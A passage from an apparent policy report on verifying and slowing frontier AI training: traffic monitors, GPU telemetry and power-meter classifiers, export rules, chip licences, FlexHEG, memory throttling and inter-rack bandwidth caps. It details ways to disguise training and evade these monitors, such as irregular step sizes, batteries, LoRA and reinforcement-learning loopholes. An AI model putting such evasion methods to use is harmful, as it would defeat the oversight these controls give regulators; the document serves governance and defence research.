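| Serving text | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | about 10 kB/s |
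| Serving images of 1024 × 1024 pixels | Stable Diffusion XL | peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Serving five-second videos | Wan2.2 | below 1 MB/s, with long pauses |

Training produced about 100,000 times as much traffic as serving text. This matches the DeepSeek-R1 estimate, but partly by coincidence, because the models, chips and number of requests differed.

Image requests came closest to training traffic, but at one request every two seconds, their peaks were still about 3,000 times lower than the traffic of a training run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe this gap in one caption as roughly an order of magnitude, which is far too low by their own numbers. Generating video was less of a problem than one might expect, because a clip takes so much computing that the machine spends most of its time working and only occasionally sends data.

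Serving exceeded 1 MB/s, the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, when a machine first loaded its model. If that limit were strictly enforced, loading a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each would take 39 hours. But loading is easy to recognise, because it happens rarely and the data flow in one direction, whereas machines in training keep sending and receiving. The verifier could apply the limit to the total over a longer period, allow occasional bursts, or have the developer load models from a server that the verifier trusts.

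In a test of low-communication training, the machines shared updates only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still produced spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, which the monitor detected.

The experiment provides no error rate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their thresholds, 1 MB/s and 2 GB in an hour, largely by looking at graphs of the same few runs. They would also let a verifier start negotiations anywhere between 1 and 10 megabits per second, and the lower end of that range, 125 kB/s, is well below the peaks for images. The image server would also exceed the hourly threshold if it kept up its peak rate, because it would send 2.5 GB in an hour. A commercial service handles far more than one image every two seconds, so a verifier can't simply apply these numbers to a larger group of chips.

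Each model fit on one or two GPUs, which made the contrast easier to see, whereas a production service may spread one model over dozens. The hardware was also dated, with the GPUs inside each machine exchanging data at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of the speed in a well-equipped A100 machine. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect similar results on better hardware, but they haven't tested it. They also haven't tested the experiments that take up much of an AI company's computing, or scientific work such as weather simulation.

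Their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts, and it did not cover every possible connection. More fundamentally, it ran as ordinary software on the developer's machines, where the developer could falsify the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge this and present the system mainly as a cheap first step that a company could install voluntarily. They estimate that engineers would need a couple of weeks to set it up. Because the system records only how much data passes, it can leave all content encrypted, but it can't tell which model a company is serving. It also doesn't detect training that fits inside a single group of chips.

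### Signals from the chips and the power supply

Measurements on the chips themselves can also reveal training inside a group. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They recorded these once a second on nine GPU models, during 1,404 runs of training, serving and unrelated work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier, a set of 400 decision trees that vote, to recognise training from half a minute of readings, and it was right 98.2% of the time.

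The classifier's false alarms would cause trouble at scale. It flagged about 3% of the periods without training, so a verifier watching 10,000 honest chips might see 300 of them flagged at any moment. Watching for longer would help if these errors were random, but less so if some legitimate kinds of work consistently look like training, which seems likely.

The method has a physical basis. Training on a token takes three times as much computing as running the model on it, because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that it also takes three times the energy, and that a developer can spread out this energy use but can't avoid it. In practice the factor of three is only approximate, because a chip generating text also spends energy fetching parameters from memory.

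Over five rounds, the researchers disguised training and then improved the classifier to detect it. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% on new types of disguise. On machines with several GPUs, it detected at least 99.6% of the training. It did worst against disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, detecting between 43% and 87%. The results for several GPUs are more relevant to large runs, but the biggest machine tested had eight GPUs, and the reference run uses 32,000.

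All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. The counters sit inside chips that belong to the developer, who could report false values unless the hardware prevents it. Rahman and Tajdari leave that protection for others to build. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores using timing and memory measurements to detect whether a GPU is active, even when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer it sits in. However, activity alone does not show that the chip is training a model.

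A verifier can also use its own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp put a current probe on the power supply of a single GPU and took millions of readings a second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the same idea to a harder case, where the recordings include short episodes of training during what the operator has declared as serving.

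Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, cite an accuracy of 97% for Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, but they doubt that inspectors will often get the close access to the chips that it requires. They propose instead a power meter at the entrance to the facility, which would detect the rise and fall in power as the chips compute together, pause to exchange gradients and start again, about once a second. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm in 1% of cases where no training was taking place.

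Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to hide the regular beat of a training run. Only one, extreme variation in the amount of work per step, hid it in a large share of the five-minute periods. In small training runs, this method raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267%. Even then, a day of observation exposed at least 87% of the runs.

All these figures come from simulated power data. The simulation of training builds on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to construct their own simulation of serving and have not compared it with a real facility. They also searched only for beats between 0.3 and 1.7 per second. A run with ten-second steps, like the one in the DeepSeek-R1 estimate, would have a beat slower than this range.

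Honest operators could cause both false alarms and missed training runs. Serving can become regular when a company processes a large batch of requests overnight, for example to evaluate a model, and the meter might then mistake it for training. Batteries between the chips and the meter can smooth out the regular power swings of a real training run, which could hide it. Data centres may have a legitimate reason to install them, since Mughees and colleagues recommend storage to protect the electricity grid from sudden swings.

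### Where the line blurs

The evidence so far concerns pretraining and similar methods, in which the machines update the model every few seconds. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because the model learns from answers it generates, and generating them is the same operation as serving a customer.

Writing the answers accounts for only a fifth of the compute, by the earlier count of about 10 FLOP per parameter and token. It takes a much larger share of the time, because a model writes its answers one token at a time. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed 60 steps of reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model, with prompt and answer lengths matched to real traffic from a Microsoft service. Writing took 49% of the time, and 58% when they lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning.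 *SortedRL* (2026) reports that writing answers of up to 16,000 tokens takes 70% of computing resources, and that memory speed limits this phase, as it does ordinary serving.

If a company uses separate machines to generate text for training, those machines do little else besides receive a new version of the model from time to time. Their power use lacks the periodic pattern of training, and their chips never run a backward pass. A classifier that reported serving would correctly describe what the chips were doing, but the verifier would still miss the training that depended on their text.

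Such machines may be identifiable by the updated versions of the model they receive. According to *SortedRL*, one round of writing takes 15 to 20 minutes for an advanced reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. If a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 is completely updated every 20 minutes, each group receives 1.34 TB per update, or 1.1 GB/s on average. That is about 1/120 of what it would receive during pretraining, but hundreds of times what it needs to serve text.

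The difference shrinks if the developer changes only a small part of the model, because there is far less to send. LoRA, a common technique, does this by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small set of added ones. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither LoRA nor reinforcement learning and warn that limits on traffic may not work against them. Rahman and Tajdari included LoRA, and a disguised version was the only type of training their final classifier missed more than half the time. Their list of ordinary training runs has no category for reinforcement learning.

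This gap is serious because reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress in AI, including much of o3's lead over GPT-4.5. A rule that exempts serving therefore has to specify who receives the text. Sensors on the chips can't detect this, so a verifier would need either traffic records, perhaps with a sample replayed, or auditors who check that the customers exist.

Ordinary serving is also starting to look more like training. Lucid Computing estimates that images take 50 to 150 bytes per token, compared with about four for text. A rack running at full capacity on image-heavy requests would take in 30 to 60 MB/s, compared with 5 or 6 MB/s for text. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, or that follow a video feed, take in images constantly, so a limit that suited chatbots would block them.

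A limit high enough for these agents is also high enough to send new parameters to a rack. A new version of DeepSeek-R1, at one byte per parameter, would take 31 hours to arrive at 6 MB/s and about three at 60 MB/s. The direction of the traffic helps distinguish these agents from pretraining, in which every group has to send gradients as well as receive them. It doesn't help with reinforcement learning, because a rack generating answers for training and a rack processing video for a customer both receive a lot of data and send out only a little text.

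## Slowing the chips themselves

A limit built into a chip goes wherever the chip goes, and it can work even if nobody knows what the chip is computing. But most such limits slow permitted work, such as serving models to users, as well as training. These limits range from caps fixed at sale to controls that an authority could adjust while the chip is running.

### Export rules

The United States already restricts chip exports by speed. It requires licences to export advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operate, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the H200 is the fastest chip Nvidia may ship to China.

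A cap on each chip doesn't cap a cluster, because a buyer can combine more of the slower chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule that also covers whole data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The rule adds together data centres that share workloads. The unit combines speed with number format:

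**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits**

An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,000 by 16 gives it a score of 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 of these chips, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Multiplying by the number of bits also removes most of the difference between formats, since a chip that is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score for both.

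At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and about a century to complete the reference run. But BIS can grant case-by-case licences to exceed the threshold.

The rule can apply to chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre starts giving restricted companies this much computing, its operator must get authorisation. But nothing in the chip enforces this, and the chip keeps running at full speed until someone notices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls themselves provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, or for what.

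### Licences that run out

A chip could enforce a limit itself if it needed regular permission to keep working. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the parts of a chip that do the calculations. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data.

A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use it twice. Once the block has checked the signature, it adds a set amount to its stored allowance. It subtracts one for every operation it performs and stops working when the allowance reaches zero. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Petrie chose this design because an authority cannot reliably send a shutdown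 signal to a chip that is hidden and offline.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would add 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on a chip like the H100. Using so many blocks is meant to protect against tampering, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding logic. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once each block also has protection against physical attacks. Payment card makers have found that such protection takes up considerable space.

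Petrie's blocks could serve as a rate limit, like the metered licences that Aguirre describes. At the speed assumed for the reference run, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day. If each daily licence covered half of that, the developer could train at full speed for twelve hours, save a checkpoint and wait for the next licence. The run would take six months instead of three. The authority would have to convert FLOP into the operations that each block counts. It would also have to limit how much allowance a chip can store, because the blocks add each new licence to whatever is left, and a developer could otherwise save up for a long burst.

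A milder version slows the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND to cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, which would effectively stop a large training run.

Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later through firmware, the basic software built into a device. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this as a precedent and think a firmware licence for existing AI chips could be ready within a year, though they rate its resistance to tampering as low. They also warn that limiting each chip's total computing doesn't limit a training run, because a developer can split the work into pieces that each stay below the limit.

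### Counting operations across many chips

A run can be stopped at an authorised total only if its chips keep a shared count. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a system called FlexHEG, which seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor called a guarantee processor. This processor monitors the data and instructions going in and out, and can block the chip if a rule is about to be broken.

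It is hard to count work only once when chips keep exchanging results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) solve this by giving every chip its own entry in a log that travels with the data. When a guarantee processor receives a log, it compares each entry with its own copy and keeps the higher figure. The sum of the entries is the total computing that could have influenced the result. A log for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

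A developer could still hide earlier training in data from outside by stopping a run at its limit, storing the unfinished model, and loading it as the starting data for a supposedly new run. Petrie and Aarne would therefore admit large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or it had existed for a certain time.

That waiting period turns a total cap into a rate limit. In the paper's example, the chips halt at 10^26 FLOP and outside data must be three months old, so a developer needs at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. On the reference cluster, that time would consist of ten stages of about nine days each and nine waits of three months. On average, the cluster would run at a tenth of its normal speed. An authority could tighten or relax the limit by changing either the cap or the wait.

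The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the designated parties sign them. To keep rules and security fixes current, it could block any chip that hadn't installed an update for, say, three months.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure. Building it into new chips gives the best protection. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take one to four years of design work, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced models for 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If a chipmaker had started in April 2025, when they wrote, the changeover would finish at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

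A quicker option is to replace the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the cluster. Other companies can make these cards, and most of the data in a large run passes through them. However, an attacker could more easily separate an added part from the chip. Updating the firmware on existing chips would be quicker still, but it relies on security features that sophisticated physical attacks can defeat, and the chip's designers would normally have to approve the update.

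### Slower clocks

FlexHEG and Petrie's blocks mainly control whether a chip may continue running. An authority could also let it continue at a lower speed. The simplest way is to slow its clock, the signal that paces its circuits. GPUs already adjust their clocks to save energy, and a chip under a power cap lowers its clock to stay within the cap. But the same power cap allows more computing with each generation of chips, since newer ones do more with the same energy.

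In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton University study published in July, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated slower clocks in different parts of a chip during the two phases of serving a language model. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which involves large matrix products. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

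Cutting the clock of the chip's internal network to an eighth of its normal speed reduced performance by 87% in prefill and 59% in decode. Slowing the main memory's clock reduced performance by 60% in prefill and 68% in decode. Performance here is the inverse of running time, so an 87% drop means the work takes almost eight times as long.

### Throttling memory

Ma and Forzani prefer controls on a chip's memory because they affect other programs less. Each GPU core has a small, fast shared memory. All the cores also use a larger second-level cache, known as L2, which keeps recently used data so that the cores don't have to fetch it from the slower main memory. The researchers designed four controls, each with several settings that take one clock cycle to change.

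The first control reduces the usable size of the L2 cache. At the lowest setting, new data can go into only 2 of every 16 slots. In a large matrix product, many cores reuse the same data, so a smaller cache forces them to fetch it repeatedly from main memory. The second control lengthens the delay before the cache handles each request. This slows decode, because the cores have little else to do while they wait, but in prefill they can usually switch to other calculations.

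The third control limits bandwidth by spacing out the cache's responses. The fourth restricts access to shared memory. A core can normally use all 32 banks of this memory at once, but at the lowest setting it can use only four, so requests have to queue.

| Control at its lowest setting | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode | Added flip-flops | Cycles to settle in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
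| L2 size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | about 80,000 |
| L2 latency | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | not measured |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | 0 | about 5,000 |

The lowest setting leaves an eighth of the resource, or makes the delay eight times as long. A loss of 80% means the work takes five times as long. About 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, are negligible on a chip with billions of transistors. That count doesn't include the circuits that would check whether an order to slow the chip was genuine, for which Ma and Forzani suggest something like Petrie's security blocks.

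The L2 size control settles slowly because data already in the closed slots stays there until the chip needs the space. Still, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed of 1.41 gigahertz. The study's figure of about 50 milliseconds appears to be about a thousand times too high. Either delay is trivial for a training run that lasts months.

All the throttling results come from AccelSim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, set up to resemble NVIDIA's A100. The researchers ran the main calculations from three language models, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, and added up the running times to estimate the effect on serving as a whole. They also ran six other kinds of program, including graphics and scientific computing. The L2 controls slowed these much less than the language models, while switching off cores slowed nearly everything. One physics simulation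 was also sensitive to the restriction on shared memory.

Ma and Forzani argue that new software couldn't recover much of the lost speed, because the programs they tested already adapt well to the hardware, but they haven't had anyone try to write such software. They aimed to slow an AI system that might be misbehaving, not AI development, and they leave others to decide when to use the controls.

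### How far this applies to training

Ma and Forzani tested no training workloads, so any effect on training is an inference. Prefill is the closer analogue because the forward pass in training also processes many tokens at once, and the backward pass consists largely of similar matrix products. Their tests with different numbers of tokens support the comparison. With 128 tokens at a time, the delay in the L2 cache had the greatest effect. The other three controls became more effective somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens and remained so up to 4,096, the largest number tested. Chips in a large training run normally process thousands of tokens at once, so a smaller L2 cache should slow them considerably, while a longer cache delay should have little effect.

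If training slowed as much as prefill, an L2 cache at an eighth of its size would lengthen the three-month reference run to 15 months. The real effect would probably be smaller, because training chips also wait for gradients and for data from main memory. Suppose matrix products take up half of each step and the rest is unaffected:

**slowdown factor = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3**

The run would then take nine months. If the chips already spend time waiting for the network, a mild restriction on their speed might barely lengthen the run.

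The model's design matters too, because each expert in a mixture of experts receives only some of the tokens, which makes the matrix products smaller and more like those in decode. The reference run also uses much newer chips than the A100. Ma and Forzani expect the same general pattern on other GPUs, but the controls might rank differently. Testing one complete training step on simulated newer hardware would resolve much of this uncertainty.

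If the analogy holds, the L2 size control would make pretraining several times slower, but the model would still write answers at 97% of its normal speed. Customers would still notice, because the model would take up to five times as long to read their prompts. The same control would do little to slow the writing phase of reinforcement learning. Lengthening the L2 delay would slow that phase, but it would slow answers to customers just as much.

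### What exists today

None of these built-in limits is ready to enforce a rule on AI training. Ansari reviewed the research and sorted 20 ways of governing AI through hardware into four levels of readiness, from those that authorities can use now to those that exist only as ideas. Most of those that act on the speed or use of chips are at the less ready levels.

| Mechanism | Readiness according to Ansari |
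|---|---|
| Export controls | usable now |
| Licences based on the compute that developers report | usable now |
| Tracking a chip's location with software | near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | needs research and development |
| Built-in off-switches and remote shutdown | need research and development |
| Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | speculative |

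Other methods available now include physical inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records. They can help a verifier find a violation, but they don't slow the chips.

Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip companies to develop on-chip counting, and another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work had started when the taxonomy appeared in April 2026, enough chips would be in use by late 2031 at the earliest. Petrie and Aarne's range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for FlexHEG is similar, although neither estimate comes from a company that has tried to build one of these systems. The taxonomy predates the Princeton study and doesn't rate its controls. The study's controls reuse familiar circuits and may need less design work, but they would also require a new generation of chips.

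The H100 already has counters that track operations and memory use. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest option, and a suitable one for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate. But the counters were designed to find faults, and they offer little protection against a dishonest owner. For international agreements, Ansari favours sealed processors like those in FlexHEG. These wouldn't have to withstand every attack by a government, as long as tampering left traces that inspectors could find.

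### Reach and control

A built-in limit would be most useful where inspectors can't go. A smuggled chip that needs a new licence every day would soon stop working, even if its owner moved it to another country. Limits on a building or on the links between racks don't have this advantage. But a new chip design wouldn't limit chips already sold. The 83,000 GPUs in Meta's data centre, for example, would run without a limit until Meta replaced them or installed new firmware. A developer that expected the rule could also stockpile older chips.

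The authority would depend heavily on a few manufacturers, as the US debate over tracking chips shows. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to track where advanced chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

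Political pressure seems to have had some effect. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia will now require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology. Eastland reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, though Congress had not yet passed it. Manufacturers would probably resist a speed limit more, since it would make the chips less valuable.

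Manufacturing is concentrated enough for governments to impose such a requirement today, because almost all of the most advanced chips come from TSMC, Samsung and Intel. China is investing heavily in its own industry, and Ansari cites a game-theoretic study in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's efforts to make its own chips. If a rival succeeded before the limits were in widespread use, the limits would apply only to countries that still bought from the current manufacturers.

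The greatest danger is that someone could misuse the power to slow or stop the chips. A thief with the authority's secret keys could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable all the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and making licences valid for days so that a network failure doesn't halt a data centre. These precautions don't protect against the authority itself. A government that controlled the licences could shut down another country's AI industry, which is why Ansari considers remote shutdown politically speculative.

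Petrie and colleagues would divide the power to issue licences among several countries. If all five members of a group had to approve every licence, no member could issue one alone, but any member could stop the chips by refusing to sign. If three signatures were enough, it would take three members to issue a licence improperly and three to block one. Countries that feared a shutdown more than a violation could require fewer signatures, or let the chips keep running at a reduced speed when a licence expired.

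## Capping the traffic between racks

Engineers can cap network traffic in an existing data centre without waiting for new chips, and even a tight cap can leave customers almost unaffected. Designs for traffic caps are also more detailed than those for any other control on training speed.

### From fixed sets of chips to pods

Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 under the name "Fixed Set", according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. A manufacturer would build chips that exchange data quickly with a small, unchanging group of other chips and only slowly with anything outside it. Such a group could run a large model but would be too small to train one in a reasonable time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a looser version that replaces the fixed group with an adjustable cap on the number of linked chips or on the total bandwidth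 between them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose putting the limit in the network equipment around the chips instead of in the chips themselves. Ordinary chips would sit in pods of about 128, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to the outside. They estimate that this would take one to two years to prepare, compared with three to five for the Fixed Set, because it works with chips already in use. However, inspectors would need access to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart want the cap to slow large training runs so much, for example by a factor of 100, that nobody would attempt one, though they don't expect it to make such runs impossible.

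In 2026 the engineering company Amodo Design built a prototype that caps the traffic of individual trays, the separate computers that slide into a rack. The prototype used data processing units, which are network cards with their own processor. These cards can enforce a limit themselves, which makes the limit harder for a developer to alter than one enforced by software on the tray's main processor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose two-machine experiment used such software, think Amodo's success makes traffic limits more credible.

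Lucid Computing published the most complete design in August 2026. It combines pods and caps with a router that sends each request to a random pod. Nobody has built it yet, though the company plans to have a test version attacked at a partner's cluster.

### Building the cap

Engineers start by dividing the data centre's machines into pods. Each pod has to be just large enough to hold the largest model the rules allow and serve it efficiently. Scher and Thiergart point out that about ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, but that adding chips, up to perhaps 128, makes serving more efficient. Lucid Computing's pod is a single rack of 72 GB200 chips, sized for a model of 6 trillion parameters. It has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory on the GPUs, about 17 terabytes of slower memory and 4 terabytes of storage. The verifier would have to limit the storage too, because a pod with more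 storage can take on a larger part of a training run.

The next step is to cut the pods off from each other by disabling the backend network, which AI Futures Project proposes physically removing. The scale-up links that join the GPUs inside each pod, described in AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale*, stay in place. Some companies also use the backend to move a conversation's working data between racks, so they would have to rewrite their serving software to keep that data within one rack.

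Removing the backend would do little on its own. In Meta's data centre with 83,000 GPUs, each GPU's frontend connection is a quarter as fast as its backend connection. A rack of 72 such GPUs could still send 1.8 terabytes per second, enough to transmit the gradient of a trillion-parameter model in about half a second. Each pod's remaining link therefore needs a traffic shaper, a device that delays data once the pod has used up its allowance. If two governments don't trust each other's equipment, each can install its own shaper on the link, one behind the other.

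Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler device, a physical switch with a slow setting of perhaps 1 megabit per second and a fast setting of 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors could see on camera which setting was in use.

All of this works only if data has no other way in or out of the pod. Lucid Computing would rely on cameras, random inspections and specially made enclosures, and inspectors would open the machines at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the supply of network cables and might enclose each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals. They consider this necessary because even a connection as fast as a 5G phone's (about 500 megabits per second) could let a pod take part in a distributed training run.

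### Random routing

A company with many pods normally uses a router to send each customer's request to a pod with spare capacity. In Lucid Computing's design, the router picks the pod at random. Pods can't contact each other directly, and a user can't choose to send several requests to the same pod.

When a model is too large to train in one pod, the developer has to spread its layers over several pods, each of which must pass its results to the pod with the next layers. If only one pod in 16 has those layers, a randomly routed message needs 16 attempts on average to reach one that does, and every failed attempt uses up some of the receiving pod's allowance. A customer's request avoids this problem because any pod that serves the model can answer it.

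The protection disappears if the data centre's owner decides which pods share a router. Lucid therefore proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically. After a reshuffle, a developer training in secret would have to move 14 to 30 terabytes into each pod, which would take about 30 to 70 hours under Lucid's cap.

Random routing also reduces performance for honest companies, because some pods will receive several demanding requests at once while others are idle. Lucid suggests letting an overloaded pod withdraw for about ten seconds, as long as only a few can do so at a time, but hasn't measured how much performance companies would lose.

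### Choosing the number

Lucid Computing starts from the most text that a rack could possibly read. It assumes that the rack works at half of its advertised peak, or 360 petaFLOP/s, and that the model uses 400 billion parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter:

**3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s ÷ (8 × 10^11 FLOP per token) = 450,000 tokens per second**

At four bytes per token, this is 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and other overhead. Image-heavy requests can raise it to up to 60 MB/s. Less data flows out, because writing is slower than reading. The rack writes about 100,000 tokens per second, which takes 1 to 2 MB/s, or about 10 MB/s if the model returns embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Lucid doubles the highest of these figures and recommends a cap of 125 MB/s in each direction, averaged over a minute, so the cap should never affect an honest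 company.

Other proposals are much stricter, but they apply to groups of different sizes. Converting them to bytes per GPU makes them comparable:

| Cap or need | For the whole group | GPUs in the group | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example cap from Scher and Thiergart | 0.125 MB/s | 128 | 1 kB/s |
| Need for text at full speed | 5 to 6 MB/s | 72 | about 80 kB/s |
| Cap of 10 MB/s per rack | 10 MB/s | 72 | 140 kB/s |
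| Cap from Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s | 2 | 500 kB/s |
| Need for images at full speed | up to 60 MB/s | 72 | up to 830 kB/s |
| Cap from Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s | 72 | 1,700 kB/s |

Per GPU, the cap of 1 MB/s is more than three times looser than the cap of 10 MB/s, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested it on machines with two GPUs each. If a verifier applied the 1 MB/s cap unchanged to a rack of 72 GPUs, each GPU would get 14 kB/s, about a sixth of what text requires at full speed. Scher and Thiergart's example would allow only about an eightieth of that requirement, but they intended it as an illustration and would adjust the cap to what each pod does.

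A cap of 10 MB/s leaves some room for text but limits image-heavy work to about a sixth of full speed. Agents that watch a screen would be slowed most. Lucid's cap is high enough for them, but it is twice the 500 megabits per second that Scher and Thiergart consider enough for distributed training. Lucid relies on the limited memory in each pod and on random routing to compensate for the higher cap.

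A company that offers both kinds of service could keep its text racks under a cap of 10 MB/s and use the looser cap only on racks that process images. Scher and Thiergart would also cap incoming and outgoing traffic separately. A pod generating long text answers needs little outgoing bandwidth, so a verifier could cap its output tightly even if it receives many images. But the more precisely the verifier tailors the caps, the more the company has to disclose about what its racks are doing, and the more often it will need permission to change their use.

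The cap also has to change with the hardware. If a new rack reads text twice as fast, its legitimate traffic doubles, and a cap with no room to spare would limit serving. The verifier only has to change a setting on the shaper to correct this, whereas changing the size of a pod would mean rewiring the data centre.

### Loading models and using tools

A model with 6 trillion parameters takes up 6 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Loading it takes about 13 hours at 125 MB/s, a week at 10 MB/s and more than two months at 1 MB/s. Companies also have to load models again after an update or a failure, so they would need an exception to all but the loosest cap.

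Scher and Thiergart would use the fast setting of their switch for this, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the 6 terabytes arrive in two minutes. Averaged over the 48 hours, that is 35 MB/s, about 280 times the rate of the slow setting, so unrestricted use of the fast setting would let a pod send and receive far more data than the cap allows. The verifier therefore has to control what passes through the fast link, for instance by allowing only incoming files from a server that holds approved models.

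Restricting the link also affects agents that use tools such as a web browser. Many of these tools run on the same machines as the model or connect to the internet from there. In Lucid Computing's design, a pod can only answer requests. To search the web, a model writes a short instruction in its answer. A program outside the pod runs the search and submits the result as a new request, which the router sends to a random pod.

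The extra traffic is small, but the pods may have to do much more reading. Serving software normally stores its working data from earlier in a conversation, so the model needs to read only the new text. After random routing, the next pod usually doesn't have that data. If an agent has accumulated 100,000 tokens of text and then uses tools 50 times, the pods must read at least 5 million tokens. That is only 20 megabytes of text, but reading it would take one rack about 11 seconds at full capacity. Lucid's figure of 450,000 tokens per second already covers such repeated reading, so the cap would not have to be higher, but the company would need more racks to serve the same number of agents.

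Lucid expects companies to manage with modest changes to their serving software. It expects research to be disrupted much more, because staff could no longer install software in a pod whenever they wanted, connect it directly to a data store, or fine-tune a model there. This is a serious restriction, given how much computing goes to experiments. Companies would have to move such work to machines outside the pods, and a verifier would have to check those machines in some other way.

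### How much slower training becomes

A rack with a cap of 10 MB/s would need

**10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours**

to send the gradient of a trillion-parameter model once, at one byte per parameter. If a step normally takes ten seconds, ordinary training becomes about 10,000 times slower. No developer would accept this, so the strength of a cap depends on how well training works with much less communication. Estimates of that range from a factor of about 10 to one of several thousand.

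Lucid Computing's estimate is for the reference run, whose 60-trillion-parameter model takes up 480 terabytes during training. A rack has 30.5 terabytes, counting its slower memory, so one copy of the model occupies 16 racks. Every token has to pass through all of them, and the corrections have to travel back, for a total of 30 crossings between racks. Under assumptions that favour the developer, the crossings add up to about 246 kilobytes per token, and one delivery in 16 reaches the right rack. A rack would otherwise process 12,000 tokens per second, so

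**slowdown factor = 12,000 tokens/s × 246 kB × 16 ÷ 125 MB/s ≈ 380**

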